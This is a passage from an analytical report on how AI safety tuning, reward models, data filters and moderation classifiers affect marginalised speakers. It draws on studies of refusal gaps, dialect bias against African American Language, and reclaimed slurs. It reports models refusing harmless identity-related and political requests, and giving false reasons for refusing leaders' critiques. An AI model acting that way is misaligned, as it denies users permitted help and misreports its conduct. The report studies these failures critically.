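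The audit also reports a "toxicity-adjusted refusal gap", which is easy to misread. A group's overall refusal rate can be high just because a benchmark contains more toxic prompts about that group. The researchers therefore calculate what the rate would be if the group's prompts had the same mix of toxic and harmless as the benchmark as a whole, and subtract this from the observed rate:

gap = observed refusal rate − refusal rate with the benchmark's mix

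Suppose a model refuses 40% of toxic prompts about a group and 10% of harmless ones, and 60% of the prompts about the group are toxic. The observed refusal rate is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 10% = 28%. With equal numbers of toxic and harmless prompts, it would be 25%, or 3 points lower.

The largest gaps in the audit are 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B, on prompts about physical disability, and 2.16 points for Teuken, a European model. (The Teuken figure appears in the audit's text, but its group-by-group table has nothing that high.) These gaps measure how far the mix of prompts distorts a group's refusal rate. They don't measure the inequality that remains, so they don't show that models treat groups within 2 points of each other. If half the prompts about every group were toxic, every gap would be zero, even if the model refused 10% of harmless prompts about one group and none about another. The refusal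 rates on harmless prompts are a better guide, but ToxiGen does not use the same sentences for each group, and its harmless statements about Jewish people may touch on more painful subjects.

Models differ from each other by much more than this. Llama-3-8B refused 17.1% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, while the larger, later Llama-3.3-70B refused 2.0%. The highest rates came from small models built for particular regions. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 50.0%, Teuken refused 32.3%, and Jais, from the Middle East, refused 31.4%. All the prompts were in English, so these figures may not reflect what someone writing in Hindi or Arabic would experience.

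Models that refused more harmless requests were not better at refusing harmful ones. Across the 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with the rate of complying with harmful ones. On a benchmark of harmless requests that sound risky, Airavata refused 40.7%, yet it also complied with 11.7% of the harmful requests included for comparison. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.8% of the harmless requests and complied with 0.2% of the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues found a trade-off between the two kinds of error when they adjusted the tuning of a single model, but some developers have evidently balanced them much better than others.

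### Refusing to attack a group

Much of the research on unequal refusals concerns hostile requests, such as asking a model to write an insult about trans women. Refusing such a request is different from refusing to respond to a trans woman.

For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests and filled each with the names of 41 groups, which gave 32,800 prompts. A typical prompt is a request for a blog post arguing that people of some nationality do not deserve education or healthcare. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama-3.1-70B. Among religions, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. They also refused often when the target was Mexicans, while refusal rates for Americans, Canadians and the French were among the lowest. Gemini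 and Llama refused more often when the target was trans men or trans women than when it was other men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

All of these requests deserved a refusal, so the groups with high refusal rates were better protected. Because the templates were identical, the name of the group must have affected the decision. If the name has the same effect in harmless requests, the group best protected from insults will also get the most unwanted refusals. The high refusal rate for harmless statements about Jewish people in the May 2026 audit is consistent with this, but Khorramrouz and Levy did not test harmless requests.

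Jokes add the identity of the speaker. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor*, used 80 templates and 33 identities to ask five models for jokes that one kind of person might tell about another. They then swapped the two identities and measured the difference in refusal rates:

asymmetry = |refusal rate (A jokes about B) − refusal rate (B jokes about A)|

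The models were more willing to write a less privileged person's jokes about a more privileged group than the reverse. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusal rate was 67.5 percentage points higher for a wealthy person's jokes about poor people than for a poor person's jokes about wealthy people. (The paper says "67.5% more often", but the figure is a difference in percentage points.) For a straight person's jokes about gay people, compared with the reverse, the refusal rate was 45.0 points higher for the same model, 37.5 for GPT-4o and 5.0 for Grok 4.

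Naming a blind person as the speaker lowered refusals by 15.6 points on average, compared with the same request with no speaker named. The charge of hermeneutical injustice would lead one to expect the opposite. But the speakers in these requests are joking about somebody else, often in a hostile way, since some templates explicitly ask for mockery. A model that writes a gay man's joke about straight people might still refuse to help him describe his own sex life.

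A second experiment by Kim and colleagues may be more relevant, although it involves no refusals. They gave models identical jokes that didn't mention identity and asked what the speaker intended. The models interpreted a joke as self-defeating in 27.5% of cases when a poor person told it to a wealthy one, and in 14.4% when a wealthy person told it to a poor one. This failure to understand a speaker because of who she is comes closer to the misunderstandings that Fricker and her successors describe than a refusal to write an insult does, but the experiment doesn't show that safety tuning caused it.

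Of the cases so far, only the refused statement of Jewish pride is the kind this report is about, in which a speaker describes herself and a model declines to engage. Refusals of people who ask about being stalked are also of this kind, and appear later with other disclosures.

### The cost of caution in other languages

Safety tuning may also make a model less useful even when it doesn't refuse. *Who Pays More for Safety?*, published in August 2026, measures this by comparing each of four large open-weight models with a copy that has had its tendency to refuse removed. This is done by finding the direction that the model's internal activity takes when it refuses, and removing that direction from its weights. Both versions then answer harmless requests that sound risky, and a third model, GPT-5-mini, judges which answer is more useful. The "safety cost" is how often the altered copy wins,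 so 50% would mean neither version has the advantage.

The researchers translated the requests into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The average cost in these languages, compared with English, was as follows:

| Model | Extra cost outside English (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 | −10.3 |

The study concludes that people who use languages other than English consistently have more harmless requests refused, but only two of the four models clearly fit this pattern. Qwen3 refused more harmless requests in English, which the researchers attribute to its safety tuning not taking effect in other languages. Their figures give this explanation little support, since Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around its safeguards) in English and to between 3.5% and 10.2% in the other languages.

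The word "cost" can also mislead. Gemma-3's cost averages 17.5% in English and about 37% in the other languages, so the judge usually preferred the safety-tuned version in both cases, though less often outside English. Removing refusals slightly damages the model in general, which partly explains the safety-tuned version's advantage.

For Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5, the difference between languages does seem to come from caution. On ordinary questions unrelated to safety, the gap shrank from 19.3 points to 6.2 for Gemma-3 and disappeared for Qwen2.5. On the hardest set of harmless requests, Gemma-3 refused 22% in English, 37% in Chinese and 53% in Vietnamese, while the stripped version refused none. On the easier sets, refusals were much rarer, and the safety-tuned answers lost mainly because they were less practical or less thorough. Users would have trouble noticing this loss because they never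 see the fuller answer.

The researchers also fine-tuned two copies of a small pretrained model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The training data was the same except that one copy received 20,000 English safety examples where the other received ordinary instructions. In this experiment, English had the highest cost of any language, at 57.9% compared with an average of 41.6% for the others. Safety examples in English may therefore make a model most cautious in English, but it is unclear why Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5 show the reverse.

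The prompts were translations of English requests about such things as security cameras and homemade explosives, so the results don't show how the models respond to what a Thai or Vietnamese speaker would write about her own life. The prompts also leave out dialects of English, which pose a separate problem that affects reward models too.

### Criticism of restrictive governments

In July 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a test of ten commercial models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The requests were for flyers and poems critical of governments and leaders. The models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. Suzor's *An Export We Don't Want* lists the permissive countries as Chile, Japan, Taiwan,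 the United Kingdom and the United States, and the restrictive ones as Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey.

Some of the reasons the models gave for refusing were false. They cited a general policy against criticising named leaders when asked for a flyer about Xi Jinping or the Saudi crown prince, but wrote the flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand and mentioned Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Oversight Board warns that such explanations are poor evidence of what caused a refusal. It could not determine whether training data, safety tuning, a deliberate restriction or some combination caused the refusals.

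The Board did not test how models respond to people inside the restrictive countries. Developers may treat those users differently, and the test was in English. But if the same refusals occur there, a Thai student who wants a leaflet against the monarchy loses help that a British student would get. The leaflet could send her to prison, which is a decent argument for caution. But a warning would deal with this danger at least as well as a refusal, and would leave the decision to her. The argument for caution is much weaker for a Thai exile in Brisbane.

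These people meet one of Fricker's conditions unusually well. They are hermeneutically marginalised in a fairly literal sense, because a state that censors its critics deliberately keeps them from contributing to the common stock of ideas. But the refusals do not show that they lack a concept. The student knows what she thinks of the king and has the words for it, though the law stops her from saying it. The refusal makes it harder for her to persuade other people, which is a serious loss of free expression, but it does not take away her means of understanding her situation.

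A model's answers could damage users' concepts more than its refusals do. The models were no more likely to refuse when the Board asked for their opinions of restrictive governments, but they were more likely to advise against protesting, often because of the risk. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story, also describes a study in *Nature* that compared answers in different languages. When asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT replied that it is not generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it replied that this depends on how you define "democracy". Someone who has heard only the official definition might need the English answer to see that there is another. The researchers attribute such differences to training data that governments have influenced, so safety tuning probably didn't cause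 this one.

### How often current models refuse

Most of the refusal rates for requests that mention identity come from models that are now old or small. Recent developer reports suggest that the strongest models, at least, now rarely refuse harmless requests about sensitive personal subjects. Anthropic reports "very low rates of over-refusal" for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 on prompts about user wellbeing, bias and other subjects that its usage policy covers.

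A low overall refusal rate can hide a high rate for a small group. Suppose that 1% of harmless requests on sensitive topics come from trans users. If an assistant refused one in ten of theirs and nobody else's, its overall refusal rate for such requests would be 0.1%. To rule this out, developers would have to publish separate rates for different groups, using requests that members of those groups wrote.

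When current Claude models block many harmless requests, a separate classifier is often responsible. Anthropic says it deliberately set the classifiers around Claude Fable 5.1 to leave a wide safety margin on cybersecurity, and that they will still block some harmless uses, though fewer than those around Fable 5 did at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran its benchmarks on Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks went to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, and most of those were science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

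A model's own tuning can still make it refuse harmless requests in these technical areas. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones. Someone who wants to describe a childhood or a marriage is unlikely to run into either problem. Someone who wants to write political criticism is more likely to be refused. The Board's ten models, some of them recent, refused about a third of the requests about restrictive countries.

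### Refusals and the four links

Strong evidence supports the first link, that safety tuning changes the answer. Xue and colleagues compared the same models before and after tuning, and the August 2026 study compared models with and without their tendency to refuse. Both found large changes in the answers to harmless requests.

The evidence for the second link, unequal effects, is weaker. Some models refuse more often when a harmless prompt names a particular group or is written in a particular language, but others show little difference or the reverse. It is also unclear whether marginalisation causes these inequalities. The high refusal rate for prompts about Jewish people may exist because developers worked hard to block antisemitism, not because they neglected the group. But a group can appear often in safety data as a target and rarely as a speaker. If the tuning examples contained thousands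 of attacks on Jews and very few Jewish people talking about their own lives, the resulting refusals would fit Fricker's account much better. Researchers would need the tuning data to find out, and developers seldom publish it.

These studies don't test the third link, because none of them observed what users could or couldn't express after a refusal. They only hint at the fourth, whether users have an adequate substitute. Refusal rates vary so much between models that a user could often get an answer by switching, if she knew to try. She could also reword her request. In the experiment by Xue and colleagues, rewording reduced refusals from 71.4% to 45.4%, but the most effective rewordings dropped the details. That matters little for a question about filing cabinets, but a woman trying to explain to a housing officer why she has to move needs the details. Carmita Wood's claim failed after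 she told the official only that her reasons were personal.

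## Training filters, reward models and dialect

A model can lose words during training, even if it never refuses a request. Engineers choose which web pages it learns from, and a reward model later scores some ways of writing higher than others. Most of the research on this concerns African American Language (AAL), a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak. An assistant might understand AAL less well than mainstream English, or it might understand AAL but not write in it. Studies of bias against the dialect seldom address whether either problem leaves AAL speakers unable to say something.

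### How ordinary tweets came to count as toxic

To build a toxicity classifier, researchers pay people to label thousands of messages and then train a model to predict the labels. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two widely used sets of labelled tweets. In one set, of about 25,000 tweets, those whose wording more closely resembled African American Language (AAL) were more likely to be labelled "offensive" (a correlation of 0.42). In the other, of about 100,000, tweets closer to AAL were more likely to be labelled "abusive" (0.35).

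Classifiers learned to associate AAL with offensiveness. One trained on the smaller set flagged 46.3% of the AAL tweets that labellers had not considered offensive, compared with 9.0% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Perspective, a public toxicity tool from Google's parent company, rated "I saw him yesterday" 6% toxic and "I saw his ass yesterday" 95% toxic, although AAL speakers don't find the second sentence rude.

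The 46.3% figure is probably due in part to how researchers collected the tweets. They searched for terms from a database of hate speech, so 77% of the set was labelled "offensive", and the classifier was trained on few harmless uses of the same words. The labellers' ignorance of the dialect also mattered. Sap and colleagues asked new workers, about three quarters of them White, whether tweets could offend anyone. For AAL tweets, 42.5% of the answers were "yes". This fell to 33.1% when the workers were told which dialect the tweet was in, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race.

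Sap and colleagues acknowledge that some labellers may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. Even so, the result is better evidence of marginalisation than the unequal refusal rates. The tweets were the same in each condition, so labellers answered "yes" more often because they had not been told about the speakers.

### Blocklists and other filters

Engineers have also removed AAL from models' training text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examines C4, a public collection of web pages used to train Google's T5 and other models. C4's builders discarded every page that contained a word from a list originally compiled to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. The list included "sex" and several slurs that some groups have reclaimed.

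The list removed 42% of the pages that a dialect classifier identified as AAL and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. It was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation. The researchers read a sample of these and judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be harmless. Several were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore the kind the list was meant to remove, but a model trained on C4 saw fewer ordinary discussions of gay people's lives.

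Deas, Vente and colleagues (*Data Caricatures*, 2025) looked for African American Language (AAL) in 12 public collections of training text. AAL made up 0.18% of the documents in the collection with the highest share, and 0.007% in another. They also tested 16 automated filters, which score pages for toxicity, quality or how likely they are to be in English. Thirteen were more likely to remove AAL than mainstream English. Filters can therefore remove pages in AAL because of low quality scores, which have little to do with safety.

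African American Language (AAL) is scarce in training data mainly because the web pages that engineers start from contain very little of it. Part of the reason is that people mostly speak AAL rather than write it. Filters reduce the share further. Deas and colleagues estimate that C4 is 0.07% AAL and would be 0.11% without its blocklist.

These percentages are also uncertain because both studies identified AAL with a classifier developed on tweets. When three AAL speakers checked a sample of the C4 texts it had labeled as AAL, they found no features of the dialect in more than half. Many of these were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% may therefore include a lot of pages that no AAL speaker wrote.

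The AAL that survives filtering is often not authentic. The three speakers judged that 51% of the texts in filtered C4 with features of the dialect were unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some appeared to be machine-generated, and others were advertisements in which companies imitated AAL. The blocklist also removed many texts that the speakers considered inappropriate or stereotyped, so dropping it would bring back some caricatures along with the genuine speech.

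This happens in pretraining, so it is not evidence that safety tuning changes an assistant's answers. But it could explain why later tuning affects some users more than others, because a model that has seen little genuine AAL has fewer examples to draw on when distinguishing a threat from a joke.

### Detoxification and perplexity

Before preference tuning became standard, engineers tried to "detoxify" models using toxicity labels like those Sap and colleagues studied. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues tested four methods on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. One method trained the model further on harmless comments. Two steered its word choice as it wrote, one with a toxicity classifier and the other with a smaller language model. The fourth had GPT-2 write ten continuations and kept the least toxic.

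Xu and colleagues measured the side effects by perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. If a model gives the n words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the words before it, then:

perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

In AAL, "he be working late" means that he regularly works late. Suppose a model gives the four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of 256 is 4, so the model's perplexity is 4, the same as if it were choosing each word from four equally likely options. If detoxification reduces the probability of "be" from 1/4 to 1/64, the product becomes 1/4,096 and the perplexity doubles to 8, although the model predicts the other three words as well as before.

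Classifier steering raised GPT-2's perplexity 2.1-fold on harmless tweets in white-aligned English, but 4.3-fold on harmless tweets that mentioned minorities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim". Before steering, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on AAL tweets as on mainstream versions of the same tweets. As the researchers strengthened steering with the second model, this ratio rose to almost 400.

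High perplexity means a model is unlikely to write a text, but it doesn't prove the model misunderstands it, so Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare continuations of 100 unfinished tweets, half of them in AAL. All the methods made GPT-2 less toxic, but the detoxified versions strayed from the subject more when the tweet was in AAL. One tweet was about confronting a man who was disrespecting a woman. With classifier steering, GPT-2 continued the mainstream version with an attempt to make the man leave. It continued the AAL version with "in heaven and he was like, 'Oh you're from Michigan'".

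The comparison is between the same model before and after detoxification, so it is good evidence that detoxification made GPT-2 worse at handling AAL. GPT-2 is very weak by current standards, and we can infer little about today's assistants from the size of the effect. But a model could still learn to avoid the dialect along with the toxicity if toxic labels and AAL occur together in its training data, in the same way that harmless phrases become refusal triggers.

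### How reward models score AAL

A reward model could produce a similar bias, because preference tuning can turn a small difference in score into nearly uniform behavior. Suppose an assistant answers AAL prompts in AAL 20% of the time and in mainstream English otherwise, and the reward model scores the mainstream answers half a point higher. With the penalty β at 0.25, training that reached its theoretical optimum would multiply the odds of a mainstream answer by e^(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4. The odds would rise from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1, and AAL answers would fall to about 3%. This could happen even if no rater had compared the two dialects, because a reward model trained on few good answers in AAL may score AAL lower.

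In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 open reward models for such a bias. They began with 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a better and a worse answer. The texts were in White Mainstream English, the researchers' name for the variety also called Standard American English. A program translated them into AAL using ten rules for grammar and ten for pronunciation. AAL speakers had checked the rules in earlier work and found that the pronunciation rules preserved meaning well (4.69 out of 5) but produced text that sounded only moderately natural (3.01).

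A reward model is accurate when it gives the better answer the higher score. All 17 models were less accurate on the African American Language (AAL) versions, by 4 percentage points on average and 7 at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. The average drop amounts to about 74 more mistakes in 1,843 prompts.

The mistakes include both too little caution and too much. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", one reward model scored an answer that supplied a PIN above a refusal, although it had scored the refusal higher in mainstream English. When someone asked for help interpreting blood test results, another scored an offer to look at them above advice to see a professional, and many users would consider the offer more useful. But when someone asked in AAL where to have a sick dog put down, a third scored a flat refusal above a sympathetic answer that suggested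 a vet.

Mire and colleagues then compared the models' scores for AAL and mainstream versions of the same text. They also used 2,365 pairs, mostly tweets, in which people had written both versions. Each effect size they report is the average difference between the two scores divided by a standard deviation. In the table, positive numbers mean that mainstream English scored higher.

| Texts scored | Models favouring mainstream | Models favouring AAL | No clear difference | Range of effect sizes |
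|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated pairs | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Human-written pairs | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |
| Replies to AAL prompts (machine-translated) | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.34 to 0.85 |
| Replies to mainstream prompts (machine-translated) | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.39 to 0.96 |

The last two rows show whether reward models give higher scores to replies in the user's own dialect. The models do so for users who write in mainstream English but not for those who write in AAL. Tuning an assistant with any of these models would push it towards answering everyone in mainstream English.

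On the human-written pairs, more models favoured AAL than mainstream English, which casts doubt on how much of this is bias against AAL itself. Mire and colleagues point out that these pairs are tweets without prompts, unlike the material that reward models normally score, which is a fair reason not to rely on that result. But the machine translations are also flawed. In one of the paper's examples, the translated answer asks the user to "uploat" her blood test results, and a reward model that penalises "uploat" may simply be penalising a spelling mistake. Mire and colleagues recommend testing with prompts and answers that AAL speakers wrote themselves, but nobody has done this yet.

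They also did not tune an assistant with these reward models, so the effect on what users read can only be inferred. The inference about dialect is fairly safe, since assistants answer in mainstream English by default. It is less clear that a 4-point drop in accuracy would make an assistant noticeably worse at helping AAL speakers.

### Whether tuning narrows what a model offers

Preference tuning may also reduce the range of words and ideas that a model offers, whatever the user's dialect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reviews research which found that, between two equally correct answers, raters tend to favour the one to which an untuned model assigns a higher probability. A reward model that predicted raters perfectly would therefore still push an assistant towards conventional answers. A marginalised group's account of an experience would then become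 rarer in the assistant's answers if it is less common in the training text than the usual account.

Most comparisons of models before and after tuning find less variety afterwards. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-14B on the same 200 questions, with each version answering every question ten times. The base model gave an average of 9.26 distinct answers per question, and the tuned model gave 3.58. For 28.5% of the questions, all ten of the tuned model's answers were essentially the same. However, the questions came from a test of truthfulness, where consistency is often desirable.

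Open-ended requests are a better test. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) reports that, on these, the base version of Llama-3-8B was 3.15 times as diverse as the tuned version, but the tuned version scored 5.95 times as high for quality. The quality scores came from a reward model, so they may reflect the raters' preference for conventional writing. Still, few people looking for words would be better off with a base model, which may continue their question instead of answering it. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that tuned models also write less varied stories, and that the larger tuned models' stories tended to vary least.

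Reward models are only one possible cause of the loss of variety in models' answers. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) tracks several models through training and finds that their answers had already become similar after fine-tuning on sample answers, and that preference tuning then made them more so. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) finds that, in the Olmo 3 family of open models, which stage reduced variety more depended on the training data. Much of that data is unrelated to safety, so even a real loss of variety may not be an effect of safety tuning.

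Some results show no narrowing, or the opposite. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compares four base models with their tuned versions and finds no significant change in its measure of stylistic divergence. The estimates range from a 14% decrease to a roughly thirteenfold increase, so four pairs were probably too few to detect an effect unless it was very consistent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that ordinary fine-tuning can leave a model's output less or more varied than the text it is meant to match.

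The effect of tuning on diversity also depends on whether researchers measure words or meanings. One study, summarised in *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026), found that tuned models used more varied words than base models across different questions, but expressed less varied meanings. Varied meanings matter more than varied words to someone who lacks a concept. A review, *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), cites evidence that preference-tuned models have less conceptual diversity than versions trained only to follow instructions, and far less than human populations.

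None of these comparisons shows whose words or ideas disappear. To find out, researchers could repeatedly describe an experience, without naming it, to both versions of a model and count how often each version produces a particular group's terms for it.

### AAL in newer models

More recent models still handle AAL worse than mainstream English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tests six tuned open models on 17,479 tweets by AAL speakers and on mainstream translations of them by Google's Gemini. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". For all six, mainstream continuations were more predictable even when the preceding text was in AAL. The preference for mainstream English was strongest with double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

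That comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. People wrote the AAL tweets, with their quirks of spelling, while a language model wrote the mainstream versions, and models can generally predict each other's writing well. The study's sentiment test is better evidence about understanding. The models labelled each tweet positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers kept only tweets whose label stayed the same after translation into mainstream English and back into AAL. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets received a different label in their mainstream version. The study includes no base models, so it can't show whether tuning caused any of this.

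The preference for mainstream English is partly a default. The researchers found a direction in each model's internal activity that distinguishes AAL from mainstream English, and shifted the activity in that direction while the model wrote. Three AAL speakers compared the results with the original model's on 200 examples, and judged the adjusted version a better match for the dialect in 73.0% of cases and the original in 9.8%. The adjustment needed no retraining, and in most of the models it did little harm to mainstream English. A developer who wanted an assistant to continue a user's text in AAL could therefore probably get closer to the dialect fairly easily.

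Dialect also affects how models describe people. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Hofmann and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4, described African Americans favourably when the prompt mentioned race, but still produced negative judgments about speakers when only dialect suggested their race. Tuning seems to have reduced open prejudice in these models without removing the underlying associations.

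*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) found similar bias against Nigerian varieties of English, as well as AAL, in judgments about housing. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and C., 2026) reports that the bias gets worse when a model compares AAL and mainstream tweets directly. Fine-tuning for fairness reduced the bias for some stereotypes when the model judged one tweet at a time, but less reliably in direct comparisons. In Fricker's terms, this bias resembles testimonial injustice more than hermeneutical injustice, since the model judges the speaker less favorably because of how she talks.

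### Do AAL speakers want an assistant that writes AAL?

Many speakers of African American Language (AAL) prefer an assistant that talks to them in mainstream English. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, a 2025 experiment, AAL speakers answered hard questions about a video, such as the colour of a woman's watch, with suggestions from two simulated assistants. They trusted the mainstream assistant more than the one that used AAL, found it less frustrating and relied on it slightly more often. Some liked the AAL assistant, and one said its answers "felt more like me talking". Others thought it sounded like a joke, or disliked the idea of someone who isn't Black programming it. People who use queer slang had no clear preference between a mainstream assistant and one that used their slang.

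In *Finding A Voice* (2025), 12 students who speak African American Language (AAL) rated written chatbots. The mainstream version did best on every quality, including trustworthiness, and the version with the heaviest AAL did worst. Eight students rated spoken chatbots, and their favourite combined an African American voice with mainstream wording.

A reward model that favours mainstream replies to AAL prompts may therefore be giving many AAL speakers what they want. This is a good reason not to treat every mainstream reply as a harm, but speakers who want an assistant to reply in mainstream English may still want it to understand AAL. They may also dislike the AAL that models produce because it is bad, which would be unsurprising if models learned some of it from advertisements.

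*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence against this last explanation. The researchers gave three models examples of AAL and asked them to continue interviews and tweets. Black American annotators rated the results about as authentic as transcripts of real speech and on average did not find them offensive, although Llama 3's tweets came close to sounding like mockery. So the models could write passable AAL when asked, even if they didn't by default.

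Sandoval and colleagues also surveyed 104 Black Americans about when an assistant should use AAL. Most wanted either mainstream English or the option to switch. They preferred mainstream English for completing emails but were more open to an assistant adapting to the user's dialect in text messages. An assistant that finishes someone's message is writing in that person's voice, so defaulting to mainstream English may replace words they would have chosen themselves.

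### What speakers might lose

These studies measured models' scores and people's opinions of assistants, but none tested whether AAL speakers became less able to explain an experience. Xu and colleagues argue that a model that handles AAL badly forces AAL speakers to switch to mainstream English, which is tiring and may discourage them from using the model. This harms them, but many also use mainstream English, so they can usually still say what they mean.

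Sometimes the switch may help. A woman writing to a housing officer who is prejudiced against AAL may get a fairer hearing if the assistant drafts her letter in mainstream English, though her account will sound less like her.

The greater danger is that the assistant misunderstands her. In AAL, "he be hitting me" means that he hits her regularly, whereas "he hitting me" usually means that he is doing it now. If the assistant writes "he is hitting me" in both cases, the letter omits that the violence is regular, which the officer may need to know to judge how urgently she has to move. Mainstream English can easily express this, so she has not lost a concept, but she would have to notice and correct the mistake before sending the letter.

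## Moderation classifiers and reclaimed words

A moderation classifier can block a user's message before it reaches an assistant that could interpret her dialect. Reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves for solidarity or pride, are especially hard to classify because the same word can express affection or contempt.

### How a classifier reaches a decision

A moderation classifier usually applies a written policy that divides forbidden content into categories. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has 14 categories, including one for hate, which covers text that demeans or dehumanises people because of characteristics such as race. Google's ShieldGemma takes a text and a policy as input and predicts whether the text violates the policy. Its score is the probability it gives to "Yes" rather than "No", and a score above 0.5 counts as a violation. Perspective, an older toxicity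 tool, relies on patterns learned from labelled comments instead of a written policy.

The operator then chooses what to do with flagged text. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes how a platform can delete a post, stop recommending it, or send borderline cases to a human moderator.

An operator who finds a classifier too strict can raise the blocking threshold, but this only helps if the classifier ranks texts in roughly the right order. If an affectionate post scores 0.8 and a hateful one scores 0.7, no threshold will allow the first and block the second. Reclaimed slurs can easily cause this, because the posts often differ in who wrote them and for whom, which the text may not show.

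### Disagreement within communities

In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 members of groups targeted by slurs to judge 300 social media posts. A third of the posts contained the b-word (a slur against women), a third the f-word (against gay men) and a third the n-word (against Black people). The annotators came mostly through organisations such as Black in AI and Queer in AI, and at least five labelled each post. They judged whether the slur was reclaimed, assuming that the post's author belonged to the targeted group. They also said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post, first if its author was a member of the group and then if the author was an outsider.

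The annotators often disagreed. The table shows how much they agreed on whether a use was reclaimed, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. It also shows the average gap between Perspective's "identity attack" score and the share of annotators who wanted the post reported.

| Slur | Annotators' agreement | Perspective's gap if the author is a member | Perspective's gap if the author is an outsider |
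|---|---|---|---|
| b-word | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| f-word | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | −0.03 | 0.42 | 0.14 |

Some disagreements came from differences in what annotators knew. One recognised a post about women wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements came from personal history. A trans interviewee did not reclaim the f-word, and regarded it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. A developer who wanted to follow "the community's" usage would therefore have to decide whose usage to follow. The sample is small and drawn largely from people who know about AI, so it can't show how common each view is, but it does show that group membership doesn't determine how someone judges a word or post.

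Perspective's scores for posts with the n-word were much closer to what annotators wanted for an outsider's post than for a Black author's. It gave every such post a score of at least 0.40. One of the posts it misjudged paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname. For the b-word, which people of all kinds now use casually, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to what annotators wanted when they imagined the author as a member of the group the word targets.

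### An audit of newer classifiers

Perspective is being retired, and many platforms are replacing it with language models. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight possible replacements on the same 300 posts. Four are built for moderation: Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI, and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation. The other four are general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3. Chance and Chang treated the label chosen by most annotators as correct, which classified about 59% of the posts as reclaimed and the rest as derogatory.

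With such a split, raw accuracy is misleading, since a system that called every post reclaimed would be right 59% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose a system calls half the posts reclaimed. It would agree with the annotators by chance on 0.59 × 0.5 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 50% of posts. If it actually agrees on 65%, κ is 0.15/0.5, or 0.30. The system that calls everything reclaimed gets a κ of zero.

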